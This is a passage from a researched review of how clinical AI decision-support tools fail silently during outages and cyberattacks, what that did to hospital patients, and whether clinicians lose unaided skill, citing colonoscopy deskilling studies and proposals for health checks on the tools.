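| Cloud or vendor failure | At once if screens go blank, late if only the alerts stop | Hours, occasionally days | Other products that depend on the same company |
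| Cyberattack | Usually within hours | Days to weeks | Records, laboratory results, imaging and often phones |
| Broken data feed | Often not | Until somebody notices | Nothing that staff can see |
| Withdrawal by the hospital, the vendor or a government | Usually, though some people miss the announcement | Weeks, or for good | Usually nothing |

Measurements exist for some vendor failures and cyberattacks. The other rows describe the usual pattern, which may have exceptions. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports an average downtime of more than 24 days when a successful cyberattack forces a hospital onto its downtime procedures.

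Even planned maintenance can leave a tool running with a broken data feed. Suppose technicians bring a server back at 4 a.m. and the tool restarts, but one of its data connections does not. Staff know the work was due to end at 4, so they have less reason to suspect a fault at 5 than they did at 3.

Clinicians may also not notice when a hospital deliberately withdraws a tool. When the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, the nurses who had complained about them presumably noticed, but a doctor returning from leave, or arriving from a hospital where the tool still ran, could have kept waiting for alerts that no longer existed. It also has to be clear who may switch a tool off. ECRI's president, Marcus Schabacker, has urged hospitals that buy AI devices to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline, according to Health Data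 Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

### One alert from the bedside to the pager

Suppose a patient on a surgical ward develops sepsis at night. Her blood pressure falls, and the hospital's sepsis software should page the doctor on call. Seven steps have to work before the pager sounds.

| Step | How it can stop | What staff see |
|---|---|---|
| The bedside monitor measures her blood pressure | The cuff slips off | The monitor usually sounds an alarm |
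| A gateway server passes the reading to the hospital network | The server hangs | Correct readings at the bedside, but no new ones in the record |
| An interface program files the reading under her name | She has changed beds, and the program still links the monitor to the previous patient | A gap in her chart, or someone else's numbers |
| The sepsis software reads the record and updates her score | The update fails, or uses old readings | Her last score, which still looks current |
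| The software compares the score with the alert threshold | An upgrade has reset the threshold | A raised score but no alert |
| A roster program picks the doctor to page | The roster is a week old | Nothing, because the alert goes to someone at home |
| The paging service delivers the alert | The pager has no signal or a flat battery | A quiet pager |

Normally, only the first of these faults sets off an alarm. What staff notice then depends on where they look. A nurse at the bedside can still read the low pressure on the monitor, which works without the other six steps. A nurse who checks the ward list on a computer may see a reassuring score based on readings from an hour earlier. The doctor, in another building, gets no page and sees nothing unusual.

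Small failure rates add up along such a chain. If each of the seven steps worked 99.5% of the time and their failures were unrelated, the whole chain would work 96.6% of the time (0.995 to the seventh power), and no alert could get through for about 50 minutes a day. These figures are only illustrative, because real failures tend to cluster, as when one failed server stops several steps at once. A single step can also fail much more often than this. In the Copenhagen trial, overloaded servers left a quarter of emergency calls unprocessed.

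The best catalogue of such breakdowns comes from research on hospital cyberattacks. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 published studies and searched Reddit for posts by patients and staff. It found 132 kinds of harm in the studies and 184 posts that described harm. Hospitals had lost the use of patient monitors, fetal monitors, pagers and internal phones. When call alarms failed, nurses gave patients bells or whistles to call for help. Some staff said patients had died while they could not reach the colleagues they needed.

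The posts are allegations, and nobody has checked them against hospital records. One alleges that a fetal monitor displayed the mother's heart rate for some time before staff realised it was not the baby's, and that the baby died. If true, this was a silent failure at the first step, with a plausible number on the screen. But fetal monitors sometimes pick up the mother's heartbeat in ordinary conditions too, so the post is not enough to show that the cyberattack caused the mistake.

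### Blank schedules in a toothbrushing trial

A better-documented silent failure comes from outside emergency care. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes Oralytics, a 70-day trial in which a phone app sent people prompts about brushing their teeth. A learning algorithm decided when to send the prompts. Each morning it also produced a backup schedule for the rest of the trial, and a separate program, the backend controller, collected the schedules and passed them to the phones.

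Early in the toothbrushing trial, the controller did not wait long enough to collect everyone's schedule and sent some participants blank ones, although the algorithm was working correctly. Staff found the fault when they noticed that very few participants had any prompts scheduled. The developers fixed it on the next business day, which was soon enough for toothbrushing prompts but would be far too late for a stroke alert.

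A participant with a blank schedule could easily have assumed that the algorithm had selected no prompt that day. The fault became obvious only when someone looked at many participants together. Hospital alerts have the same problem, and a broken feed can go unnoticed for longer when the emergency is rarer. If alerts arrive at random and a ward gets one sepsis alert a day on average, it will have none on 37% of days, so a day without alerts is weak evidence of a fault. If the whole hospital averages 20 a day, a working tool has less than a 4% chance of sending none in a given four-hour period. At a hospital that averages one stroke alert every two days, working software has a 22% chance of sending none in a given three-day period.

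Other faults in the same work were easier to handle. The Oralytics algorithm crashed twice, and the phones used the last backup schedule they had stored until the developers restarted it the next day. In a second trial, MiWaves, the research team removed some fraudulent participants, but the algorithm did not receive the change and gave one participant the prompt decision intended for another. This resembles the table's example of a monitor that sends readings to the wrong patient's record. The message looks normal and arrives on time, so a check for missing messages would not catch the error.

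### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, and technicians had to repair each one by hand. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) measured what happened to US hospitals that used Epic's record software. They were already scanning hospitals' internet connections every few hours to detect ransomware attacks, so they could compare the day of the outage with the two weeks before it.

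Scans detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. One of the two sets of scans checked the connections through which record systems exchange data with other software. It found 128 outages on the day of the failure, compared with an average of 6 a day beforehand, so the update probably caused nearly all of them.

The researchers then tried to work out what 1,098 disrupted services were for. They judged that 239 (22%) dealt directly with patient care, including systems for viewing scans, reading records and monitoring babies during labour. More than half were irrelevant to care, such as donation pages, or impossible to identify. Of the hospital services whose recovery they timed, about 58% were back within six hours and 8% were down for more than 48 hours.

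These figures measure only connections. Scans every two and a half to three hours can miss a short outage, and they can't show whether doctors inside the hospital had found a workaround. Tully and colleagues think many doctors probably lost access to decision support, but they inferred this from the loss of record systems. They also had no data on treatment times or deaths.

A failure like this one can take down only some of a hospital's computers, which makes it harder to recognise. The faulty update affected only Windows machines running CrowdStrike's software, so a doctor's computer could have been working normally while the server that generated the alerts was down.

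### Hospitals near a ransomware attack

On 1 May 2021, ransomware (malicious software that locks files until someone pays) infected Scripps, a San Diego health system with four hospitals and more than 1,300 beds. Local media reported that the hospitals lost access to their electronic records, imaging systems and telemedicine. Clinicians went back to paper, ambulances took emergency patients elsewhere, and the disruption lasted four weeks.

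Scripps told NPR (2023) that it had taken its own network down to prevent further damage and had restored it in stages. A staged recovery could cause silent failures. If a sepsis tool comes back online before anyone has entered the blood pressures that nurses wrote on paper, it will calculate scores from an incomplete record.

Two studies measured the effect on a neighbouring health system whose computers kept working. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) examined 19,857 visits to the system's two emergency departments. *Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes at Untargeted, Adjacent Hospitals* (Pham, Loo and colleagues, 2024) examined cardiac arrests at the same two hospitals.

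| | Four weeks before | Four weeks of the attack | Four weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left without seeing a clinician | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment space | 21 min | 31 min | 23 min |
| Suspected strokes | 59 | 103 | 65 |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |
| Median time from arrival to CT scan, suspected strokes | 19 min | 18 min | 20 min |
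| Cardiac arrests outside hospital | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| Of these, patients who survived with good brain function | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The departments treated more than twice as many confirmed strokes as in the month before, yet patients with a suspected stroke got their scans just as fast. Times to clot-dissolving drugs and thrombectomy did not increase either, though only 16 patients received one of these treatments during the attack. But patients in the waiting room waited longer for a treatment space, and more than twice as many left before a clinician saw them. The extra load therefore seems to have mainly affected people not yet identified as emergencies, a group that would also include patients missed by a decision tool.

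The stroke times start when the patient reaches the hospital, so they exclude a likely source of delay, namely any extra minutes an ambulance spent driving past a closed emergency department.

Survival with good brain function after cardiac arrest fell alarmingly, from 4 of 10 patients to 1 of 22 (P = 0.02). The result is fragile, because one more good recovery among the 22 would have raised the P value to about 0.06, above the usual 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance. Pham and colleagues had incomplete data on ambulance journeys, how long patients had been in arrest, and whether anyone had witnessed the collapse or tried resuscitation. They suggest that crowded hospitals or longer journeys may have contributed, but call the explanation based on longer journeys speculative. The number of arrests that ambulance crews attended across the county did not rise significantly, which suggests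 that more arrest patients went to these two hospitals because the others were closed to ambulances.

Both studies show what happens when patients move to hospitals with working tools but too little room. Neither measured care inside the hospitals that had lost their systems. Patients have moved in the same way elsewhere in the state. *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (2024) covers attacks in California between 2014 and 2020. According to Straw and colleagues, it found that emergency visits fell temporarily at the attacked hospitals and rose at those nearby.

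San Diego's geography also helped, because each of the two neighbouring hospitals was less than a mile from a hospital under attack. Another study that Straw and colleagues cite found that the nearest unaffected hospital was four to seven times farther from rural hospitals under attack than from urban ones.

### Deaths in hospitals under attack

*Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) provides the strongest evidence from inside attacked hospitals. The researchers linked a database of ransomware attacks on US hospitals between 2016 and 2021 to records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. They focused on patients already in hospital when an attack began. New arrivals are harder to study because attacked hospitals turn many ambulances away, which changes the mix of patients.

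Comparing these patients only with people whose stay had ended in the previous five weeks would be misleading, because sicker people stay longer and so are more likely to be in hospital on any given day. At comparison hospitals not under attack, patients present on the day were 2.8 percentage points more likely to die in hospital than those whose stay had already ended. At the attacked hospitals, that gap was 1.2 percentage points wider.

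After adjusting for age, illness and type of admission, Neprash and colleagues estimated the extra risk at 1.27 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 0.4 to 2.1). Using a second set of comparison hospitals, they estimated it at 1.40 points. About 3.7% of all patients in the data died in hospital, so these estimates amount to a relative increase of 34% to 38%, or 13 to 14 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. Leaving out the two largest attacks lowered the estimates only slightly, to 1.15 and 1.26 points, though the first was then no longer significant at the 5% level. Straw and colleagues report the total as 69 to 76 Medicare deaths over the six years, or about one a month.

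The study design makes cause and effect fairly believable, because hospitals can't predict when an attack will come and patients already admitted did not choose to be there during one. Some doubt remains about what the extra deaths mean. In an earlier draft of *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days. Some patients may have died in hospital who would otherwise have died soon after going home or to a hospice, or the 30-day estimate may have been too imprecise to show a real increase.

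Neprash and colleagues found no significant increase in deaths among patients already in neighbouring hospitals. The estimate for hospitals in the same region was 0.13 points (confidence interval about −0.2 to 0.4). This neither supports nor contradicts the cardiac-arrest figures from San Diego, which mostly concern patients who collapsed elsewhere and came in by ambulance.

Patient volume at the attacked hospitals also fell by 17% to 24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). Staff who had lost their computers may therefore have had more time for each patient, and deaths might have risen further if patient volume had not dropped.

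The WannaCry attack of May 2017 was shorter and had less effect. It infected more than 80 hospitals in Britain's National Health Service, but security experts halted it in less than 24 hours. Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, found that infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day that week. According to Dameff and colleagues, the analysis showed no difference in deaths. But it included only deaths in emergency departments, so it would have missed the ward patients who account for the American result.

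According to *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks* (McDill, 2026), Neprash is now leading a further study of attacks on rural hospitals and on safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor and uninsured patients.

### Separating the tool from everything else

In all these attacks, hospitals lost many systems at once, and decision support was probably not the most serious loss. In the invented stroke case, if only the stroke software fails, the radiologist can still open the woman's scan and see the blockage. If the imaging system fails, a neurologist at home can't see the scan, and somebody has to read it on the scanner's own screen. Without the records, staff can't look up whether she takes a blood thinner, which may rule out the clot-dissolving drug. Without the laboratory system, her clotting test comes back late, by phone or on paper.

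No amount of skill at reading scans makes up for missing records and results, and a lost imaging system can delay the decision itself.

Reports from real attacks contain examples of each loss. One clinician's Reddit post described a four-hour delay for troponin, a blood test for heart damage. Doctors in one of the studies that Straw and colleagues reviewed could not see patients' earlier angiograms before doing a new one. In another, staff who missed an allergy at admission were unlikely to discover it later on the ward. Along with the tools, some hospitals lost the guidelines for urgent conditions that they kept on their internal websites.

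The 2024 attack on Synnovis, which runs laboratories for London hospitals, comes closer to the loss of one function. According to Straw and colleagues, reports linked it to 170 incidents of patient harm from cancelled transfusions and operations, and to one confirmed death. Even so, the attack doesn't show the effect of losing decision support alone. A sepsis score that used blood results would have become less reliable when the results stopped arriving, but doctors at the bedside would have lacked the same results.

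If losing nearly everything at once raised the risk of death by 1.3 or 1.4 percentage points, as the American figures suggest, then losing only the decision tools probably raises it by much less, as long as everyone knows they are down. This reasoning is weaker for hospitals that have come to depend on more software since 2021, and it doesn't extend to silent failures. In a ransomware attack, nobody takes the absence of an alert as reassurance, but the students in the prescribing experiment missed far more errors when they wrongly believed that software was checking their work.

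A direct estimate would need records of times when a decision tool failed but everything else kept running. Tully and colleagues know of no organisation in the United States that can track the state of hospitals' technology in near real time, and their own scans can't show what is happening inside a hospital. ECRI expanded its reporting network in August 2026 to collect and investigate errors involving AI in patient care (ECRI, 2026). These reports could provide individual cases but not a rate, because staff can report only the failures they notice.

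## Whether clinicians lose the skill to work without the tool

Suppose the stroke software fails in the least harmful way, with everyone aware that it is down and the scans, records and phones all working. The neurologist opens the woman's scan at once but has to find the blockage unaided, after two years in which the software usually found it first. If the search takes ten minutes instead of three, or the neurologist misses the blockage, there could be several reasons.

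### Lost skill, lower effort and skill never learned

The neurologist may once have read these scans well and become worse through lack of practice, which is deskilling. Or the neurologist may still have the skill but have got used to looking quickly, because the software catches most of what a quick look misses. A neurologist who trained in a hospital that already had the software may never have learned to find blockages without it.

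*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* uses Berzin and Topol's term "never-skilling" for a failure to learn a skill, and points out that experienced clinicians can have the same gap in kinds of cases they have seldom seen. It also describes "mis-skilling", in which people pick up bad habits from a tool's mistakes.

When a doctor performs poorly without the tool, the remedy depends on the cause. A doctor who has stopped looking carefully may recover as soon as someone announces that the software is off. A doctor who has lost the skill needs practice, and one who never had it needs teaching, but there is no time for either during an emergency.

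To separate the causes, researchers could test doctors on a fixed set of old scans before the tool arrives, give the tool to a random half of them for several months, and then test everyone again without it. In the second test, some doctors would read the scans as part of an ordinary shift. Researchers would tell the others beforehand that no software was checking their work and that their results counted. The table shows the results expected from each cause for doctors who had used the tool.

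| Cause | Before the tool | Afterwards, on an ordinary shift | Afterwards, when told that results count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | Good | Worse | Still worse |
| Lower effort | Good | Worse | Close to the old score |
| Skill never learned | Poor | Poor | Poor |

A further test some weeks after the tool's removal would show whether performance recovers by itself. Trainees have little earlier skill to measure, so researchers would have to compare them with trainees who had spent the same time training without the tool. Studies so far have used only parts of this design.

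### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

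Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after it arrived, while doctors were getting used to it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average. The main measure was how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

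| | Before the software | Afterwards, software off | Afterwards, software on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Examinations that found an adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

Across the 1,443 examinations without AI, adenoma detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval [CI] 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, 95% CI 0.53 to 0.89). A commentary in the same journal, quoted by Scimex, called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

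These colonoscopies were not emergencies. All the patients were outpatients, an adenoma usually takes years to become a cancer, and the study did not measure how quickly the doctors found anything. The study is relevant to urgent care because it examined whether experienced doctors get worse at searching images after a few months of help from software.

### Other explanations for the fall

The study did not randomly assign patients to the periods before and after the software arrived. The later patients had a median age of 59, compared with 62 earlier, and 45% were men, compared with 38%. The higher share of men should have raised the detection rate, because men have more adenomas, while the lower age should have reduced it. The researchers adjusted for both, but they divided age into under 60 and 60 or over, which treats a 61-year-old and an 80-year-old alike. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial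 Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considered remaining differences between the patients a major concern. She also noted that these doctors' overall detection rate of 25.7% was well below the 35% target for American doctors, who might respond differently.

Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were busier or more tired. However, the study counted only diagnostic examinations, not the screening examinations that had stopped, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less than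 this count. The suspension could still have changed which patients came.

Another reason for doubt is that the detection rate on days when the software was on, 25.3%, was also lower than the 28.4% before it arrived, although chance could explain that difference. A loss of unaided skill should appear mainly when the software is off, so if that drop was real, a change in the patients or working conditions may have lowered the rate on all days. Alternatively, the doctors may have become worse and the software made up for only part of the loss, which is the explanation Budzyń and colleagues favour. They add that trials comparing colonoscopy with and without AI may exaggerate the software's benefit, because using it may have made the doctors worse without it.

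Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, repeat the criticism that other measures did not fall significantly, which would be odd if doctors had lost skill. This objection is weak for the total number of adenomas, since doctors found 0.54 per examination before and 0.43 afterwards. That drop of about a fifth is similar to the drop in the main measure, though less certain statistically. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, did not change, and doctors found six cancers before and eight afterwards. This pattern would fit doctors who overlooked small growths but still saw the obvious ones.

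Detection fell at all four centres, and most at the two with the highest initial rates. In UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, Shazia Siddique of the University of Pennsylvania concluded that the best performers had declined the most. Budzyń and colleagues point out that this pattern could be regression to the mean. A centre that has an unusually good three months by chance will probably do less well in the next three, with or without new software.

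Even if the software caused the fall, the study can't show whether the doctors lost skill or made less effort. The researchers suggest that people who rely on such tools become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without them, which sounds more like lower effort. Osmani also questioned whether doctors with so much experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they may have changed their habits. Shorter inspections of the bowel would point to lower effort, but the researchers had no data on inspection time.

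Doctors and researchers also debated the study in letters to the journal. Levartovsky and Kopylov cited an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the software was on. They inferred that doctors wait for the software's marks instead of searching systematically. But the experiment does not show how the same doctors search when the software is off.

In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the examination when software takes over one part. They consider this harmful only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills that doctors need when the software is missing or wrong. In reply, Budzyń and two co-authors called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials to test whether the effect is real.

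### Later studies in Norway and Japan

Norwegian researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of a similar tool (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). They recorded how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) at least 5 millimetres across.

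| | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors did about as well after losing the software as they had before getting it. The odds ratio was 0.93, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12, so the study does not rule out a modest loss of skill. It also excluded growths smaller than 5 millimetres, which the Polish doctors may have been missing.

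The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the software. After its removal they did no worse than at the start, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. But an average of 17 months passed between their first and last phases, and improvement from ordinary practice in that time could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

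When the Polish doctors' unaided detection fell, they were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors no longer have the software. If so, it was probably a change in habits and not a lasting loss of skill. Detection could still fall in an unexpected outage, because doctors will have been using the tool until it failed.

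A Japanese hospital installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and followed 53 doctors for three years. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) compared 2,356 examinations with AI and 2,356 similar ones without it. In the examinations without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve, and those who started with low rates did not get worse.

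*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, describes the result as reassuring but notes that all the data came from one hospital, that no beginners took part, and that some of the researchers had helped develop the software. The doctors could also have improved for other reasons over the three years.

A letter on the Japanese results, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers in the examinations without AI. It suggests that the software distracts doctors by drawing attention to trivial growths. Because the researchers did not randomise the patients, undetected differences between the two groups could also explain the higher numbers.

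None of these three studies randomly assigned doctors to use the software or work without it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

### Pilots and emergency clinicians

Pilots are a closer comparison for urgent work because they may have to take over at once when something goes wrong. According to Margondai and colleagues, a 2014 study by Casner and co-authors found that automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact. But their minds wandered more, and they became less aware of the situation and less able to diagnose failures and decide what to do next. In their reply to the letters, however, Budzyń and his co-authors cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that excessive automation has also weakened manual flying.

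If doctors follow the pattern in Casner's study, they will take longer to rebuild their understanding of the patient's condition and decide on treatment, but will carry out the treatment as well as before. This is an inference from pilots, who hand over more of their work to machines than doctors do.

Direct evidence from emergency care is scarce. Electrocardiogram software has been in use for decades, and many doctors read recordings poorly without help, but poor scores alone do not show that they lost skill by using it. *EYE-ECG* cites a 2020 meta-analysis of 78 studies in which medical students interpreted recordings correctly 42% of the time and cardiologists 75%. The students were still learning the skill, so they are unlikely to have lost it, and the meta-analysis did not compare the same people before and after they began to use software. The poor scores of students working without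 software in the prescribing experiment do not show deskilling either.

In the Copenhagen trial, dispatchers did almost as well without alerts as with them, which suggests that they could still do the job. But nobody compared their performance in the trial with their performance before they had the software, so a small decline could have gone unnoticed.

Most of the other evidence is opinion. In interviews for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, clinicians feared that junior doctors would stop practising electrocardiogram interpretation if software gave them the diagnosis. Respondents to the survey in *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine* worried that physicians who constantly relied on AI would feel helpless when it failed. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Eric Poon,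 chief health information officer at Duke Health, as saying that "everybody is uncomfortable" when the AI is not there. Discomfort may slow a decision even when the skill is intact, but none of these sources measured decisions. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* states that there is no direct evidence of deskilling in ultrasound examinations.

Over longer periods, people can forget how to do work that a machine does for them. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes accountants who had forgotten how to do several routine tasks by the time they lost an automated system they had used for more than a decade. Clinicians who have relied on a tool for ten years may be more like these accountants than like the Polish doctors after three months. But clinicians who still do part of the task every day should forget less than people who have handed over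 all of it.

### People who learn with AI

Lenharo also describes a trial relevant to skills people never acquire. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task and prompted a random half to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers with the assistant scored 50% and the others 67%. The group with the assistant did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors, which is also important when taking over from a failed tool.

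*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with similar results. High-school students who practised mathematics with unrestricted access to ChatGPT did better during practice than students without it, but worse in the later exam, when nobody had AI. A version that gave hints instead of full answers prevented this loss.

Maier and colleagues then tested whether people could learn more without such restrictions. Their 704 participants practised fractions online, most of them with a language model that gave guidance by default and the full answer on request. Between exercises, some received feedback on how much help they had requested and what that meant for their learning. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer with no help or only general guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer.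 Everyone then took a test without AI.

The feedback roughly halved the odds that participants would ask for a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47) and improved their test results (odds ratio 1.51). For someone with a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, an odds ratio of 1.51 would raise the chance to about 69%. The points had no detectable effect on either measure. The participants were learners practising arithmetic, not clinicians, and they took the test straight after practice. The experiment supports feedback as a teaching method, but does not show that it would preserve a neurologist's skill over several years.

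AI can also help people learn skills that last after the help ends. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, learners used a surgical robot to stitch a kidney wound in a training model while AI showed them the path an expert would take. They remained ahead of other learners in three sessions without this guidance. They had still been practising the skill with the AI's help because they did the stitching themselves.

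In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those trained conventionally. But the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, and its result would show better unaided skill only if the software was off during those later colonoscopies.

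Evidence from older technologies also suggests that help does not always weaken skill. Margondai and colleagues cite meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They point out that a calculator leaves most of the reasoning to the student, whereas generative AI can do that as well. A stroke alert also supplies a conclusion, so a trainee who sees it before studying the scan may miss the practice of interpreting the scan independently.

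### Ways to preserve unaided skill

Some skills may not be worth preserving as long as the technology that replaces them is available. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System, told Tanner that he used to worry about younger surgeons who operated through small incisions and did not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. As the technology improved, surgeons could handle many of these complications without opening it. Reading stroke scans is different because someone still has to do it when the tool is down.

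Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Lenharo, "There is no established solution against deskilling right now." The most common proposal is to schedule periods of work with the AI switched off. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend this for routine work or simulation, Levartovsky and Kopylov for trainees, and Siddique for experienced doctors.

None of them cites a trial of the idea, but the colonoscopy studies provide an indirect test. After the software arrived, the Polish doctors still did nearly half of the examinations in the study without it. If the software reduced their unaided detection, this much practice was not enough to prevent the decline. The Japanese doctors also worked in a hospital where half the rooms had no AI, and their unaided detection did not fall. Unaided work alone may not help if doctors don't find out what they missed. Reading old scans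 with known answers would give them that feedback.

Switching off a tool for practice can also harm patients. The Houston hospitals began thrombectomy sooner with stroke software and its messaging system, so a day without them could delay real treatment. Practicing on old scans avoids this risk. A department could also let the software keep alerting the stroke team while a trainee reads the scan without seeing the software's result.

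Another proposal is for clinicians to record their own decision before they see the tool's answer. This should give them regular practice at the whole decision, even when the tool is working. Budzyń and his co-authors write in their reply that behavioural research suggests such techniques might help restore critical thinking. The doctors in the intensive-care simulation chose a dose first and then stopped most of the dangerous recommendations, but because all of them chose first, the study could not show how much this helped. It also tested them with the tool's advice, rather than without it after months of use. The evidence here does not test whether deciding first preserves unaided skill.

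Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to measure performance separately with and without AI. Self-assessment is a poor substitute for these measurements. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 157 first-year medical students in which at least 95% overestimated how well they had taken a history or examined a virtual patient. Experienced doctors may judge themselves better, but they too can miss a gradual decline in their skills if the software usually catches their mistakes.

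Routine records may not reveal such a decline either. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, a department would need about 820 unaided examinations from before the tool arrived and another 820 from afterwards. Most stroke centres would need years to see that many patients with a blocked large artery. A department could get an answer much sooner by testing its doctors on a fixed set of old scans with enough blockages, including some in the small branches, where software often misses them. It could also time each reading to find out whether doctors working without the tool have become slower as well as less accurate.

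## How a tool can signal its limits and hand over in time

Even a neurologist who reads scans well has to know when a scan needs reading, and in the invented stroke case the phone showed no alert. Software can signal its limits in three ways. A running check reports that the tool has stopped or is getting no data, and it is the only one of the three that would have caught the stuck queue. A test for unfamiliar cases picks out patients unlike those in the tool's training data. Deferral passes a case to a clinician when the tool's confidence is low.

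### Checking that the tool is running

A running check compares what the software has done with what it should have done by now. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) recommends recording whether an algorithm made its decisions at the right times, from the right inputs and by the rules its developers intended. For stroke software, that means comparing the time the scanner finished each scan with the time the software returned a result. The clock has to start when the scanner finishes, not when the software receives the scan, because otherwise a scan that never arrives, like the one in the invented case, would never count as overdue.

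How long to wait for a result before sending a notice depends on how fast the tool normally works. *Examining Deployment and Refinement of the VIOLA-AI Intracranial Hemorrhage Model* (2025) describes three months' use of a program that looks for bleeding inside the skull. The program took 3 minutes on average to return a result, and the radiologist's report took 35. A notice after 10 minutes without a result would therefore come well before the average report. In the invented case, it would have reached the neurologist at 2.40, which is 25 minutes before the radiologist opened the scan.

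The tool should also show clinicians when it is working. If every processed scan has an entry such as "checked 2.34, no large-artery blockage found", clinicians can see that a scan without one hasn't been checked. These entries should appear on the scan list, not as phone alerts. The bleeding study covered about 24 patients a day, of whom fewer than two had a bleed, so sending a phone message for every negative result would make the important messages easy to miss.

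A check on the tool can fail too. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots, lists out-of-date information, wrong thresholds, interrupted service and too many alerts among the causes. A check that runs on the same server as the tool stops when the server stops, so it should run elsewhere and show when it last succeeded.

Even a well-designed check of a tool can miss an alert that never reaches anyone. COMPOSER, a sepsis program at the University of California San Diego, collects patients' data every hour. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes its use in two emergency departments, where the alert appears only when a nurse opens the patient's chart. If the nurse responds to the alert with "no infection suspected", the software holds back further alerts for 8 hours, and after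 either of the other two answers, for 12 hours. These rules limit interruptions, but a patient can get worse in the meantime without a new alert, and a check of the servers and data would find no fault.

### Detecting unfamiliar patients

A check that the tool is running can't detect a patient unlike any in the training data. *Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* warns that a standard model may still produce a confident prediction for such a patient.

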